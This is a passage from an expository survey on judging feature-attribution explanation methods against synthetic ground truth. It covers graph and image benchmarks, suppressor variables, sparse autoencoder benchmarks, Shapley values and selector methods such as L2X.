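GESN applies one layer with fixed random weights repeatedly, while GIN and GC have separate trained layers. Integrated gradients sums gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and CAM (class activation mapping) computes each node's contribution to the final score.

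On GESN, both explanation methods score perfectly against the neighbour-counting list but look mediocre against the planted shape. Fontanesi and colleagues concluded that GESN had learned to count neighbours, while GIN and GC had learned the planted shapes. Their figures support this conclusion better for GIN than for GC, whose explanations match the neighbour-counting list slightly better than the planted shapes on this dataset.

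The argument is also partly circular, because it uses explanation methods to find out what the networks learned. On a different task, integrated gradients gave GIN a perfect score for counting neighbours, while CAM gave it 0.82. The researchers suggest that integrated gradients favours well-connected nodes when the nodes have no informative features. A more direct check would be to add one edge to the random part of a graph that contains a cycle and see whether the network's prediction changes to "house", which would show that it is counting edges.

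### What high accuracy can guarantee

All these networks had excellent accuracy, but accuracy can still be a useful check. If the designer knows the best accuracy any model could reach without a certain feature, a model that exceeds this limit must be using the feature.

A test dataset can use the formula from CorrAL, Y = (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1), with four independent fair bits and no other columns. Without A0, a model can still determine the label unless A1 = 1 and B0 and B1 are not both 1. In those rows, which make up ½ · ¾ = 37.5% of the data, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best possible accuracy without A0 is therefore 100% − 37.5%/2 = 81.25%. By symmetry, the limit is the same for the other three features, so a model with 90% accuracy must use all four.

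The method works only for strongly relevant features. If the table also contains a copy of A0, a model can reach 100% accuracy without A0, so the designer cannot show from accuracy alone that a model uses A0.

When every combination of feature values can occur and the features fully determine the label, a model with perfect accuracy must agree with the label's formula everywhere, so it uses exactly the strongly relevant features. A model with slightly lower accuracy may use different features. In the earlier example where the label was the sign of X1 + 0.05·X2, a model that ignores X2 is still right in 98.4% of rows. Even a perfect score on 1,000 test rows is compatible with a true error rate of 0.3%.

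High accuracy is also weak evidence that a model ignores irrelevant features. In a model with 98% accuracy, an irrelevant feature may still change the prediction in a few percent of rows, and an accurate explanation would then give that feature a nonzero score.

### Data that force a model to use the planted features

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* applies the accuracy limit to real images. Its designers wanted to add a feature, such as a watermark on a medical scan, and be sure that the model used it. Simply making the watermark match the label would not be enough, because a model could still rely on the medical content. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) therefore weakens the original content first:

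1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Add the watermark according to the new label.

A model that ignores the watermark can now be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time, or 70% if r = 0.7. If a model reaches 95% and we then assigned watermarks at random, its accuracy would fall to 70% or less, so its prediction would have to change on at least 25% of the images. The watermark therefore meets the earlier definition of relevance to a model by a wide margin.

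However, the guarantee that the model uses the watermark does not rule out that it also uses other features. With r = 0.7, the original content still predicts the label to some extent, so a model may reasonably use both. With r = 0.5, the original content does not predict the label, but a model can still memorize some of it from a small training set.

The guarantee also applies to the watermark as a whole, not to each part of it. A network may recognize the watermark from one corner, and an explanation that highlights only that corner would then be correct. If only one class has a watermark, the evidence for the other class is the watermark's absence, much as the absence of a house was the evidence for "cycle" in the graph example.

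Domeniconi and colleagues instead made everything except the planted object uninformative. They placed six kinds of shape (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or outlined) on detailed backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They varied the shapes' colour, size, position and rotation, and sampled the backgrounds for all six classes from the same distribution. The test images had different backgrounds from the training images. Because their networks reached about 99% test accuracy, they concluded that it was reasonable to treat the shape's pixels as the correct explanation.

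This design gives good evidence that the networks didn't classify images by their backgrounds, but weaker evidence that they used the whole shape, since corners alone can distinguish a square from a circle. Outlined and filled shapes are separate classes, so a network has to detect whether the inside is empty to tell them apart. But the answer list counts the pixels inside an outlined shape as wrong, because they belong to the background.

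Domeniconi and colleagues used this answer list to judge measures of explanation quality. Of these measures, Average Drop agreed with the list least. Small errors in the list probably wouldn't change that result, but they might change which of two closely ranked measures comes out ahead.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) presents a generator of synthetic graph data designed to avoid the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified, namely redundant explanations, weak predictors and trivial answers. Even so, the ranking of methods on this data did not carry over to real data. According to Chaszczewicz, the SubgraphX method did best on the synthetic data, while gradient methods led on three real datasets that the researchers had modified to have a single correct explanation.

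### Models built by hand

Designers can remove the uncertainty about what a model learned by not training it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argued that designing the data alone is not enough. They trained a network on images with planted objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre.

They therefore set a network's weights by hand. Its task is to decide which of several known colours covers the most pixels in an image. The building block is ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers x and i,

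ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The network combines these pieces as follows:

1. It tests whether x equals N by subtracting "x is greater than N" from "x is greater than N − 1".
2. It runs this test on a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results and subtracts 2. After another ReLU, the result is 1 only if all three values match the target colour.
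3. It counts the matching pixels for each colour and turns the counts into class probabilities.

Every pixel of the winning colour therefore counts equally for the prediction, every pixel of a competing colour counts against it, and the background has no effect. With 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, the network resembles a small conventional image classifier.

Any wrong score for this network must come from the explanation method. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, correctly concentrated its scores on the coloured patches. But it gave some nearby pixels with similar colours scores of opposite sign.

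Zhang and colleagues also added channels that disturb the output whenever a pixel has a colour outside the design, to imitate the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. They found that these channels make tests that alter pixels and measure the output unreliable, which supports the worry about the blanked-out bird.

A gradient method may do badly on a hand-built network for a reason that rarely matters in trained networks. If we treat the colour value x as continuous, the network's test for "x equals N" peaks exactly at N, and changing x in either direction lowers the output. The slope at the peak is undefined, so software has to pick a value by convention. Zhang and colleagues present their evaluation as a way to show that a method is not reliable for every model of a certain kind, and they say that passing it does not establish that the method is reliable for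 all such models.

For tabular data, the designer can give the attribution method a formula to explain instead of a trained network. For example, if columns X1 and X2 are identical, the model can be f = X1. The correct answer is then X1 alone, and any credit given to X2 reflects the data rather than the model. Readable trained models, like the decision trees of Müller and colleagues, are a compromise. Training determines which features the model uses, but the researcher can still see them by inspecting the model. But a method that explains small trees or linear models accurately may fail on a large neural network.

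### Planted directions in language-model research

Researchers who study the inside of language models have the same problem, because nobody knows which concepts a trained model represents. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a large collection. Ideally, each direction corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as a profession. (Researchers usually call these directions features, although they are not columns of a dataset.)

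Since the true directions are unknown, researchers use indirect benchmarks to compare autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested three of these benchmarks on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, a generator with 16,384 planted directions. To produce an activation, the program selects which directions are active, draws a strength for each, and adds up the scaled directions. Some directions are active much more often than others. About two-thirds of all the directions form 128 trees, in which a direction can be active only if its parent is, as with a general concept and its special cases.

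Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, each with 4,096 units, where a unit is one learned direction with its own on/off signal. The main quality score pairs each autoencoder's learned directions with planted ones and averages the similarity within pairs. It therefore measures how well each autoencoder learned the planted directions instead of assuming that it did. Chanin then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the autoencoders in the same order:

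- **Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from a few units.
- **Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** switches off the units most important for one concept and checks that this harms a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for related ones.
- **Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on examples where two concepts always occur together, switches off the units linked to the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

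The table shows the rank correlation between each benchmark and the quality score, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Each setting is the number of units used (1, 4 or 16 for sparse probing, and 10, 100 or 500 for the others).

| Benchmark | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, for concepts that combine directions | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
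| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its usual setting of ten units, TPP had almost no relationship with quality. Its correlation with a second measure, which checks whether units switch on at the right times, was −0.69.

Even at ten units, where SCR looks acceptable, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one that Chanin built directly from the planted directions. At larger settings, better autoencoders tended to score worse.

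Sparse probing did best, but it distinguished poorly between good autoencoders. With 16 units, nearly all of these autoencoders detected single planted directions with over 99% accuracy, even though their quality scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

For one part of the test, Chanin assumed that the autoencoders, which have room for only a quarter of the planted directions, learned roughly the 4,096 most common ones. The rest served as a control, on which a benchmark's scores should not correlate with quality. TPP's scores correlated with quality more strongly on the control directions (0.42 at ten units) than on the others. That counts against TPP if the assumption holds, but some autoencoders may have partly learned some of the control directions.

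The evidence against TPP and SCR comes from a real language model as well as from synthetic data. Chanin also trained autoencoders on activations from Google's language model Gemma 2, and with 500 units both benchmarks gave lower scores as training went on. If those scores were accurate, they would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse.

The synthetic results on SCR also depend on the generator. SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the artificial data, so a researcher testing only one version could have concluded that SCR was excellent. Sparse probing's good result may also depend on the generator, since real activations may not be sums of fixed directions as the artificial ones are.

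## Features that help a model but are unrelated to the label by themselves

An attribution method can lose marks for crediting a feature that the model really uses, if that feature is unrelated to the label by itself. Two columns are enough to show how. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, D is standard normal noise, and the features are

X1 = Y + D and X2 = D.

Guessing the label from the sign of X1 is right in 84% of rows, while guessing from X2 is right in only 50% because D is independent of Y. But X1 − X2 equals Y, so a model with both features is always right.

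Statisticians call X2 a suppressor, a feature that is independent of the label but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. X2 can help even if it cancels only part of the noise. The best model is right in 88% of rows if X2 has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in X1, and in 95% if the correlation is 0.8.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A model can then use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, although age alone does not help predict who has the disease. In photographs, parts of the background can reveal the lighting and so help a model recognize the object in front.

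### Two definitions that disagree about X2

X2 is strongly relevant by the definition of John and colleagues. For example, if X1 = 0.5, the probability that Y = 1 is 73%, and learning that X2 = −0.5 raises it to 100%. A feature-selection method that drops X2 is therefore wrong for both the minimal-optimal and all-relevant problems.

Haufe, Wilming and their co-workers apply a different standard to explanations. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, require that the features an explanation marks as important all belong to the set

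{ Xj : Xj and Y are not independent }.

Haufe and colleagues say that an attribution method has the statistical association property if any nonzero, statistically significant score for a single feature Xj implies that Xj and Y are associated. By this criterion, crediting X2 is a false positive.

The argument for the criterion is that people can misread explanations. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to correct the marker level. A doctor who sees that sex is "important" may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

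A method satisfies the criterion as long as it gives no credit to features unassociated with the label, even if it also gives none to associated features. A method that scores every feature zero therefore passes. The criterion was proposed as a necessary condition for a correct explanation, not a full definition of one.

### The criterion on XOR

If X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and Y = X1 XOR X2, neither feature by itself is associated with the label. An explanation therefore cannot correctly credit either feature, and one that credits both contains two false positives.

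In 2021, Wilming and colleagues noted that all the information about a class can lie in the dependencies between features, but they left a definition for such cases to future work.

The data alone cannot always distinguish interactions like XOR from suppressors, which is a problem for any rule that credits the interactions but not the suppressors. Suppose a designer draws two independent fair bits, Y as the label and D as noise, then records X1 = Y XOR D and X2 = D. This is the yes/no version of the suppressor example, since X1 is the label scrambled by noise and X2 is the noise. The resulting table has exactly the same distribution as planted XOR, where X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and the label is their XOR. X2 is a suppressor in the first recipe and a planted feature in the second, and nobody can tell from the table alone which recipe the designer used.

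### What common methods give X2

For the original example, we can calculate the scores that different methods give the model f = X1 − X2. We use a row with Y = 1 and D = −2, so X1 = −1 and X2 = −2. The table includes the redrawing and inferring versions of SHAP from the last section.

| Method | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, redrawing | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, inferring | 0.12 | 0.88 |
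| Permutation importance, all rows | 4 | 2 |
| Pattern, all rows | 1 | 0 |

Permutation importance is the increase in squared error after shuffling a column. Pattern is the covariance between a feature and the model's output.

Both versions of SHAP give X2 credit. The inferring version gives it most of the credit in this row because X1 = −1 alone suggests the wrong label, and adding X2 corrects the prediction.

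Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived such scores in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* for a general version of the example, in which X2 only partly matches the noise. LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that would flip a prediction) all involved X2. Pattern and FIRM both gave it zero. FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature across real rows.

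They also pointed out that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's, so keeping only the top-scoring features doesn't solve the problem. However, a weight that large depends on the units. If X2 recorded D/3 instead of D, its weight would have to be −3. In their two-feature model, standardizing both columns always makes the suppressor's weight smaller in magnitude than the informative feature's.

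Tests that alter features and measure the model's performance support crediting X2. In the example, shuffling X2 adds new noise instead of removing the existing noise, and accuracy falls from 100% to 76%.

### The linear image experiments

Wilming and colleagues tested the criterion in 2021 on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. They put the label's signal in the upper-left and lower-left patches. A separate noise pattern covered the upper left and upper right, so the upper-right pixels were suppressors. All pixels also had correlated background noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regression on them.

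At the highest signal strength the classifiers were almost perfect, but the explanations differed widely. The researchers scored them by the area under the ROC curve, counting only the signal pixels as correct. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. SHAP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two related methods for neural networks came close to 1. Permutation importance rated the upper-right patch, which contained no signal, as more important than the lower-left patch, which contained signal and no noise pattern.

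The experiment shows clearly that many methods assign importance to suppressors, but it is weaker evidence that Pattern explains models well. In these data, a pixel belongs to the answer list exactly when its covariance with the label is nonzero. Pattern computes each pixel's covariance with the model's output, which is almost the same quantity when the model is accurate. A researcher could get a similar map without a model by using the labels instead of its output.

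Covariance also misses some features that satisfy the criterion. For example, X3 in Friedman's function has a symmetrical effect, so Pattern would give it a score of zero even for a perfect model.

### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to tasks that a linear model cannot solve. Their benchmark has images of 64 × 64 pixels, with 40,000 images per dataset, containing shapes made of four blocks, as in the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

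- **Linear:** a T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner.
- **Multiplicative:** the same shapes, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
- **Rigid:** a T or an L at a random position and rotation.
- **XOR:** both shapes in every image, each brighter or darker than the background. The label depends on whether the two match.

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlate, so a model can use the pixels around a shape, called suppressors, to estimate and subtract the noise inside it. The researchers applied 16 attribution methods to three kinds of model with at least 80% accuracy.

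Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter that ignores the model beat nearly all of them on the rigid and XOR tasks. No method was best overall.

The comparison between backgrounds varied the strength of the shapes as well as the correlations, because the researchers adjusted that strength to reach the required accuracy. On the multiplicative task, the shape's weight was 0.64 with white noise and 0.04 with smoothed noise. Only the XOR task used the same weight, 0.1, for both. The edge filter's success can be explained by the shapes' fairly sharp outlines, which the smoothed background lacks. These outlines give a clue to the correct features that has nothing to do with the label.

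XAI-TRIS also changed the criterion, so that a feature may be important if it is associated with the label "or is associated to it by construction". The XOR task needs this addition because each shape is bright and dark equally often in both classes, which makes every pixel independent of the label before a final rescaling of each image. However, the article describes its answer list for XOR as equivalent to the original criterion, under which the list would be empty.

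### Removing the credit after training

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended Pattern to explanations of single predictions. Their method, PatternLocal, works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear model around the row of interest, as LIME does.
2. Give each training row a weight that falls with its distance from that row.
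3. Using these weights, compute the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output, and divide by the output's variance plus a small penalty.

They illustrate it with three features, X1 = S1 + D, X2 = S2 − D and X3 = D, where S1, S2 and D are independent normal variables and the label is the sign of S1·S2. They call X3 the suppressor and show that PatternLocal gives it zero credit, while the gradient generally doesn't. But X1 and X2 are each independent of the label too, and PatternLocal credits both. This is correct if the aim is to find the planted interaction, but it violates the strict association criterion.

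The proof that X3 gets exactly zero credit uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and weighting rows by distance changes those covariances. If all three hidden variables have variance 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, X3 still gets 40% as much credit as X1 at a point where S1 = 0 and S2 = 1. The gradient gives X3 100% as much credit as X1 there. X3's credit under the weighting approaches zero only as the neighbourhood becomes very wide, when the weighting is no longer local.

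On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, except on the rigid task with smoothed noise, where edge filters matched or beat it. The most informative experiment kept the signal strength fixed on a smaller XOR dataset and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. This isolated the effect of correlation, which the original benchmark did not do. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable.

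The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The distance in the table measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and the error is the share of importance outside them. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Error, all scores | Distance, top scores | Error, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
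| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

PatternLocal improved on LIME, but integrated gradients did better when all scores counted. When only scores above 0.9 counted, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but 83% of its remaining importance lay outside the lesions. For integrated gradients, the average was 54%, but it varied greatly between images. These results don't support the article's summary that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

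The tuning also favoured PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings to match the planted answers on validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several gradient methods had none.

### Removing the correlations before training

Suppressors work through correlations between features, so removing the correlations might disable them. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried four whitening transformations and a related technique, partial regression, on 8 × 8 versions of XAI-TRIS. They trained new models on the transformed images and applied the same 16 attribution methods.

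Three closely related transformations, including one called sphering, helped most. They raised average scores on smoothed noise almost to the level for white noise, although the gains differed between attribution methods. Partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict, helped least, along with a whitening method that depends on pixel order.

The theory for two features gave nearly the opposite ranking, with only partial regression removing the suppressor's weight from the best model. The researchers explain that this result doesn't extend to larger numbers of features and conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection against crediting suppressors.

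The example with X1 = Y + D and X2 = D shows a further difficulty. The transformed columns are:

| Transformation | New X1 | New X2 | Accuracy from new X2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y + D | D | 50% |
| Partial regression | Y | (D − Y)/2 | 84% |
| Sphering | (2Y + D)/√5 | (2D − Y)/√5 | 69% |

After partial regression, the best model uses only the new X1, which equals X1 − X2 and so still depends on the original X2. The new X2 is now informative about the label, so crediting it is no longer a false positive under the association criterion, and the designer should draw up a new answer list. The whitening study instead scored the transformed images against the original shapes. Its higher scores show that importance moved towards those shapes, but not that the models stopped using the background.

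### The case for crediting X2

An explanation meant to describe the model should report X2. The best possible accuracy without X2 is 84%, so any model that exceeds this must use it. A developer who deleted X2 because its score was zero would turn a perfect model into one that is wrong in at least 16% of rows.

Chen and colleagues defend this kind of explanation for cases where the model itself makes the decision. They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features separately with both versions of SHAP, then replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the redrawing version's ranking.

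This result follows almost directly from the definitions. For a linear model, a feature's score under the redrawing version is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. The experiment is still a good illustration of what such scores are for, since an applicant can use them to see which entries on the form affect the bank's decision.

Their second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso and found that the inferring version ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because it spreads credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. They therefore recommend it for learning about the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial.

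Neither choice satisfies the association criterion, since both versions credit X2. Much of the difference between the criterion and the redrawing version depends on what it means to change X2. Editing the value of X2 while leaving X1 alone changes the output of X1 − X2. If the noise itself changes, X1 and X2 change by the same amount and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues have the second kind of change in mind when they question whether such a model "uses" X2 at all.

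Changing a suppressor's value can change a prediction without changing the outcome, so an explanation that helps an applicant get a loan may do nothing to help them repay it. In an audit of a hiring model, a nonzero weight on sex doesn't show whether the model uses a link between sex and job performance or removes the effect of sex from a biased test score.

Haufe and colleagues accept that people need different explanations for different purposes, and that a developer may want just a list of the features a model uses. They object to reading such a list as information about the label.

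### What a benchmark has to declare

A benchmark's designer has to say which question the scores should be used to answer before treating credit given to a suppressor as an error. The table gives the correct answers for the suppressor example and for planted XOR.

| Question | X1 = Y + D | X2 = D | Either XOR feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the feature associated with the label by itself? | Yes | No | No |
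| Does it add information once the other feature is known? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does editing its cell change the output of X1 − X2 (or X1 XOR X2)? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the recipe connect it to the label? | Yes | No | Yes |

XAI-TRIS in effect defines the correct features by the recipe used to generate the data. That is a legitimate choice, but the designer has to publish the recipe, because the data alone may not determine which features are correct. A benchmark that tests for each feature's association with the label by itself should leave out pure interactions or accept that no method may credit them. If a benchmark tests which features the model uses, crediting X2 is correct whenever the model depends on it, and the designer has to check that it does, for example by using the 84% accuracy limit.

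The designer should also report credit to suppressors separately from credit to irrelevant features. Suppose the table had a third column of random numbers, independent of everything else, and the model ignored it. Crediting that column would be a wrong answer to all four questions, while crediting X2 would be a wrong answer to only two. In an image benchmark with a correlated background, a single false-positive score counts both errors together, so a method that correctly highlights the pixels the model uses to cancel noise can score as badly as one that highlights pixels at random.

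## Finding the right answer for a single prediction

A feature can be strongly relevant across a dataset and still make no difference to a particular prediction. Suppose the label is X1 OR X2, where X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and a model computes exactly this function. Both features are strongly relevant. But when both equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one feature at a time gives both a score of 0.

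Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, give a different answer. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output for someone who knows only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of Xi is the average of

v(S with Xi added) − v(S)

over every possible order of revealing the features, where S contains those that come before Xi.

When no feature values are known, the expected output is 0.75. Learning that X1 = 1 raises it by 0.25 to 1, and learning X2 afterwards adds nothing. In the other order, X2 gets the 0.25 and X1 gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.125.

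| Input (X1, X2) | Output | Drop in output from setting X1 or X2 to 0 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.375 and −0.125 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.375 and −0.375 |

The function and the data are fully known here. The two rules disagree because one measures the effect of changing a single bit, while the other divides up the difference between the prediction and the average output. A designer has to choose a rule before marking any explanation wrong.

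### Exact Shapley values

Under the inferring version of SHAP, calculating v(S) for every set S requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. These distributions are unknown for real data, so nobody can calculate the exact Shapley values. With synthetic data, the designer knows them. For example, if X1 and X2 are jointly standard normal with correlation ρ, then given X2 = x, X1 is normal with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ².

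*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a library built on this idea. It trains a model on synthetic data and computes that model's Shapley values for each row. Since the answer describes the trained model, a low score can't be due to the model having learned something unexpected. The main drawback is computing time, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature.

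One test used a neural network trained on features with correlations of 0.5 and measured how closely each method's scores correlated with the exact values. The redrawing version of SHAP reached 0.81, while SHAPR, a variant that accounts for dependence between features, reached 0.93. We would expect this gap when the exact values come from the inferring version, the library's standard definition. The library can also compute exact values for the redrawing version, and SHAP would probably have scored higher against those.

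The same approach can generate data that resembles a real dataset. Liu and colleagues took a wine dataset with 11 measurements, generated normally distributed features with the same correlations, and labelled the new rows with a model fitted to the real wines. Unlike plasmode simulation, this method replaces the real features with generated ones whose distribution is known. SHAPR again came closest to the exact values, with a correlation of 0.95.

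### Answers from the label's formula

An option that takes less work is to derive each row's answer from the formula that generated its label. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) does this for three tasks, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding noise. In the linear task, a feature's importance is its weight times its distance from the average. In the other two, it is the feature's value times the slope of the score. All three tasks use the absolute value of the result.

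This choice of rule matters when functions are curved. One of the class scores has the form sin(X1) + X2². The table shows how three rules would divide credit when X1 = 1 and X2 = 0.8, assuming independent standard normal features.

| Rule | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value times slope | 0.54 | 1.28 |
| Drop in score from setting the feature to 0 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Shapley value | 0.84 | −0.36 |

X2 is the more important feature under the first rule but the less important one under the second. Its Shapley value is negative because 0.8² is less than 1, the average of X2².

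Katakam scored explanations only on rows that the network classified correctly, because the network may have used other features to reach a wrong answer. This precaution is sensible, but the blame problem also affects correct predictions. The test labels contain noise too, so a network that followed the formula perfectly would be counted as wrong on any row whose label the noise had changed, and that row would be left out.

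More seriously, on the two nonlinear tasks the networks fit every training label, including those changed by noise. They had therefore memorized some noise, very probably using the irrelevant columns, so an accurate explanation could score lower for crediting those columns.

Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, also multiplies each feature's value by a slope, but first filters the slopes to remove directions that rarely matter across the training data. It gave irrelevant columns the least credit on all three tasks. On the interaction task, for example, it gave them 40% of the total credit, while SHAP gave them 50%. The filter might reduce their credit even if the network uses those columns. AGOP-IxG's similarity to the answer formula doesn't explain its lead, because the unfiltered method has the same form and did worse than SHAP on every task.

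### Interventions on the trained model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, changed the inputs of the trained model and recorded how its output responded. Their table has three features, each between 0 and 1 in 100 equal steps. The label is 1 when

0.5·sin(πX1/2) + 0.25·sin(πX2/2) + 0.125·sin(πX3/2) > 0.6.

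They trained a neural network on about four million rows. Only about 1.03 million different inputs exist, so if the rows were a random sample, about 98% of the test rows also appeared in training. The network's F1 score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles new inputs. This doesn't undermine the answers, because they describe the network as it is. The overlap even helps, because the network has seen nearly every altered row.

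To "remove" a feature, they lowered its value by one step, or 0.01, and used the change in output as its importance. They then measured how much these importance values overlapped with each method's scores. They scaled both sets to sum to 1 and added up the smaller of the two values for each feature, so perfect agreement gives 1.

| Method | Overlap with the answer |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 |
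| LORE | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

LORE builds a small decision tree around the row, DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input, and KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that works with any model.

The test strongly favours the gradient, because the change in output over a very small step is almost the definition of a gradient. Its score of 0.98 confirms that the software works, but it is weak evidence that gradients explain predictions better than the other methods do. To see how much depends on the step, take the weighted sum in the label's formula at X1 = 0.9, X2 = 0.5 and X3 = 0.2. The shares of importance are:

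| Intervention | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the feature by one step | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Lower the feature to 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

X1 contributes most of the sum, but its curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so a small change in X1 barely affects the sum. Integrated gradients with the study's starting point of 0 would give exactly the second row for this sum. Those values correctly measure each feature's contribution, but their overlap with the one-step answer would be only 0.52.

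The researchers also tested explanations of bird silhouettes, where the intervention deletes a whole part, such as a wing. The gradient's overlap was only 0.38, and its scores separated important from unimportant pixels no better than chance. The images and the network also differed, so the larger intervention may not be the only reason. Repeating the table experiment with steps of 1, 10 and 50 levels would isolate the effect of intervention size.

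### Methods that learn which features to pick

Some explanation methods train a network, called a selector, to choose a few features for each row. A second network, the predictor, receives only those features and learns to predict the label or the output of the model under study. The two networks train together, so the selector learns to choose features that improve the predictions. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which picks a fixed number of features. *INVASE* (Yoon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of the same name that lets the number vary between rows.

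The L2X study used four synthetic datasets. In three of them, the list of correct features is the same for every row, which can be misleading. One label depends on

−100·sin(2·X1) + 2·|X2| + X3 + e^(−X4).

If the formula is taken literally, its first term is larger than 10 in absolute value in about 94% of rows, while the other three add up to about 3 on average. X1 therefore usually determines the label by itself, but the answer list marks all four features as equally correct in every row.

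In the fourth dataset, X1 is usually close to 3 or −3, and its value determines which other features affect the label. The label depends on X2 to X5 when X1 is near 3 and on X6 to X9 when it is near −3. The correct list for a prediction contains X1 and the group that applies to that row. A later sentence in the article reverses the groups, so anyone rebuilding the data should check the code. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the two clusters of X1 values overlap around 0, where features from both groups could count as important. However, if each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, only about 0.1% of rows fall on the wrong side of 0.

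The scoring is a bigger problem. Chen, Song and colleagues reported the median rank of the correct features in each row. With five correct features, a perfect ranking puts them in places 1 to 5, for a median of 3. A method that ranks the other four first and the switch last, in tenth place, also gets a median of 3. L2X scored best on this dataset, but we can't tell from the median rank whether it found the switch.

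### Hiding the prediction in the choice of features

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the training procedure behind L2X and INVASE rewards omitting the switch. The selector can use the switch to choose the matching group of features, then leave the switch out, because the group itself determines which formula the predictor should use. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves a related result for a feature that matters only through whether it is above or below a threshold. The selector can omit such a feature when it falls on one side, and the predictor can use its presence or absence to determine the side.

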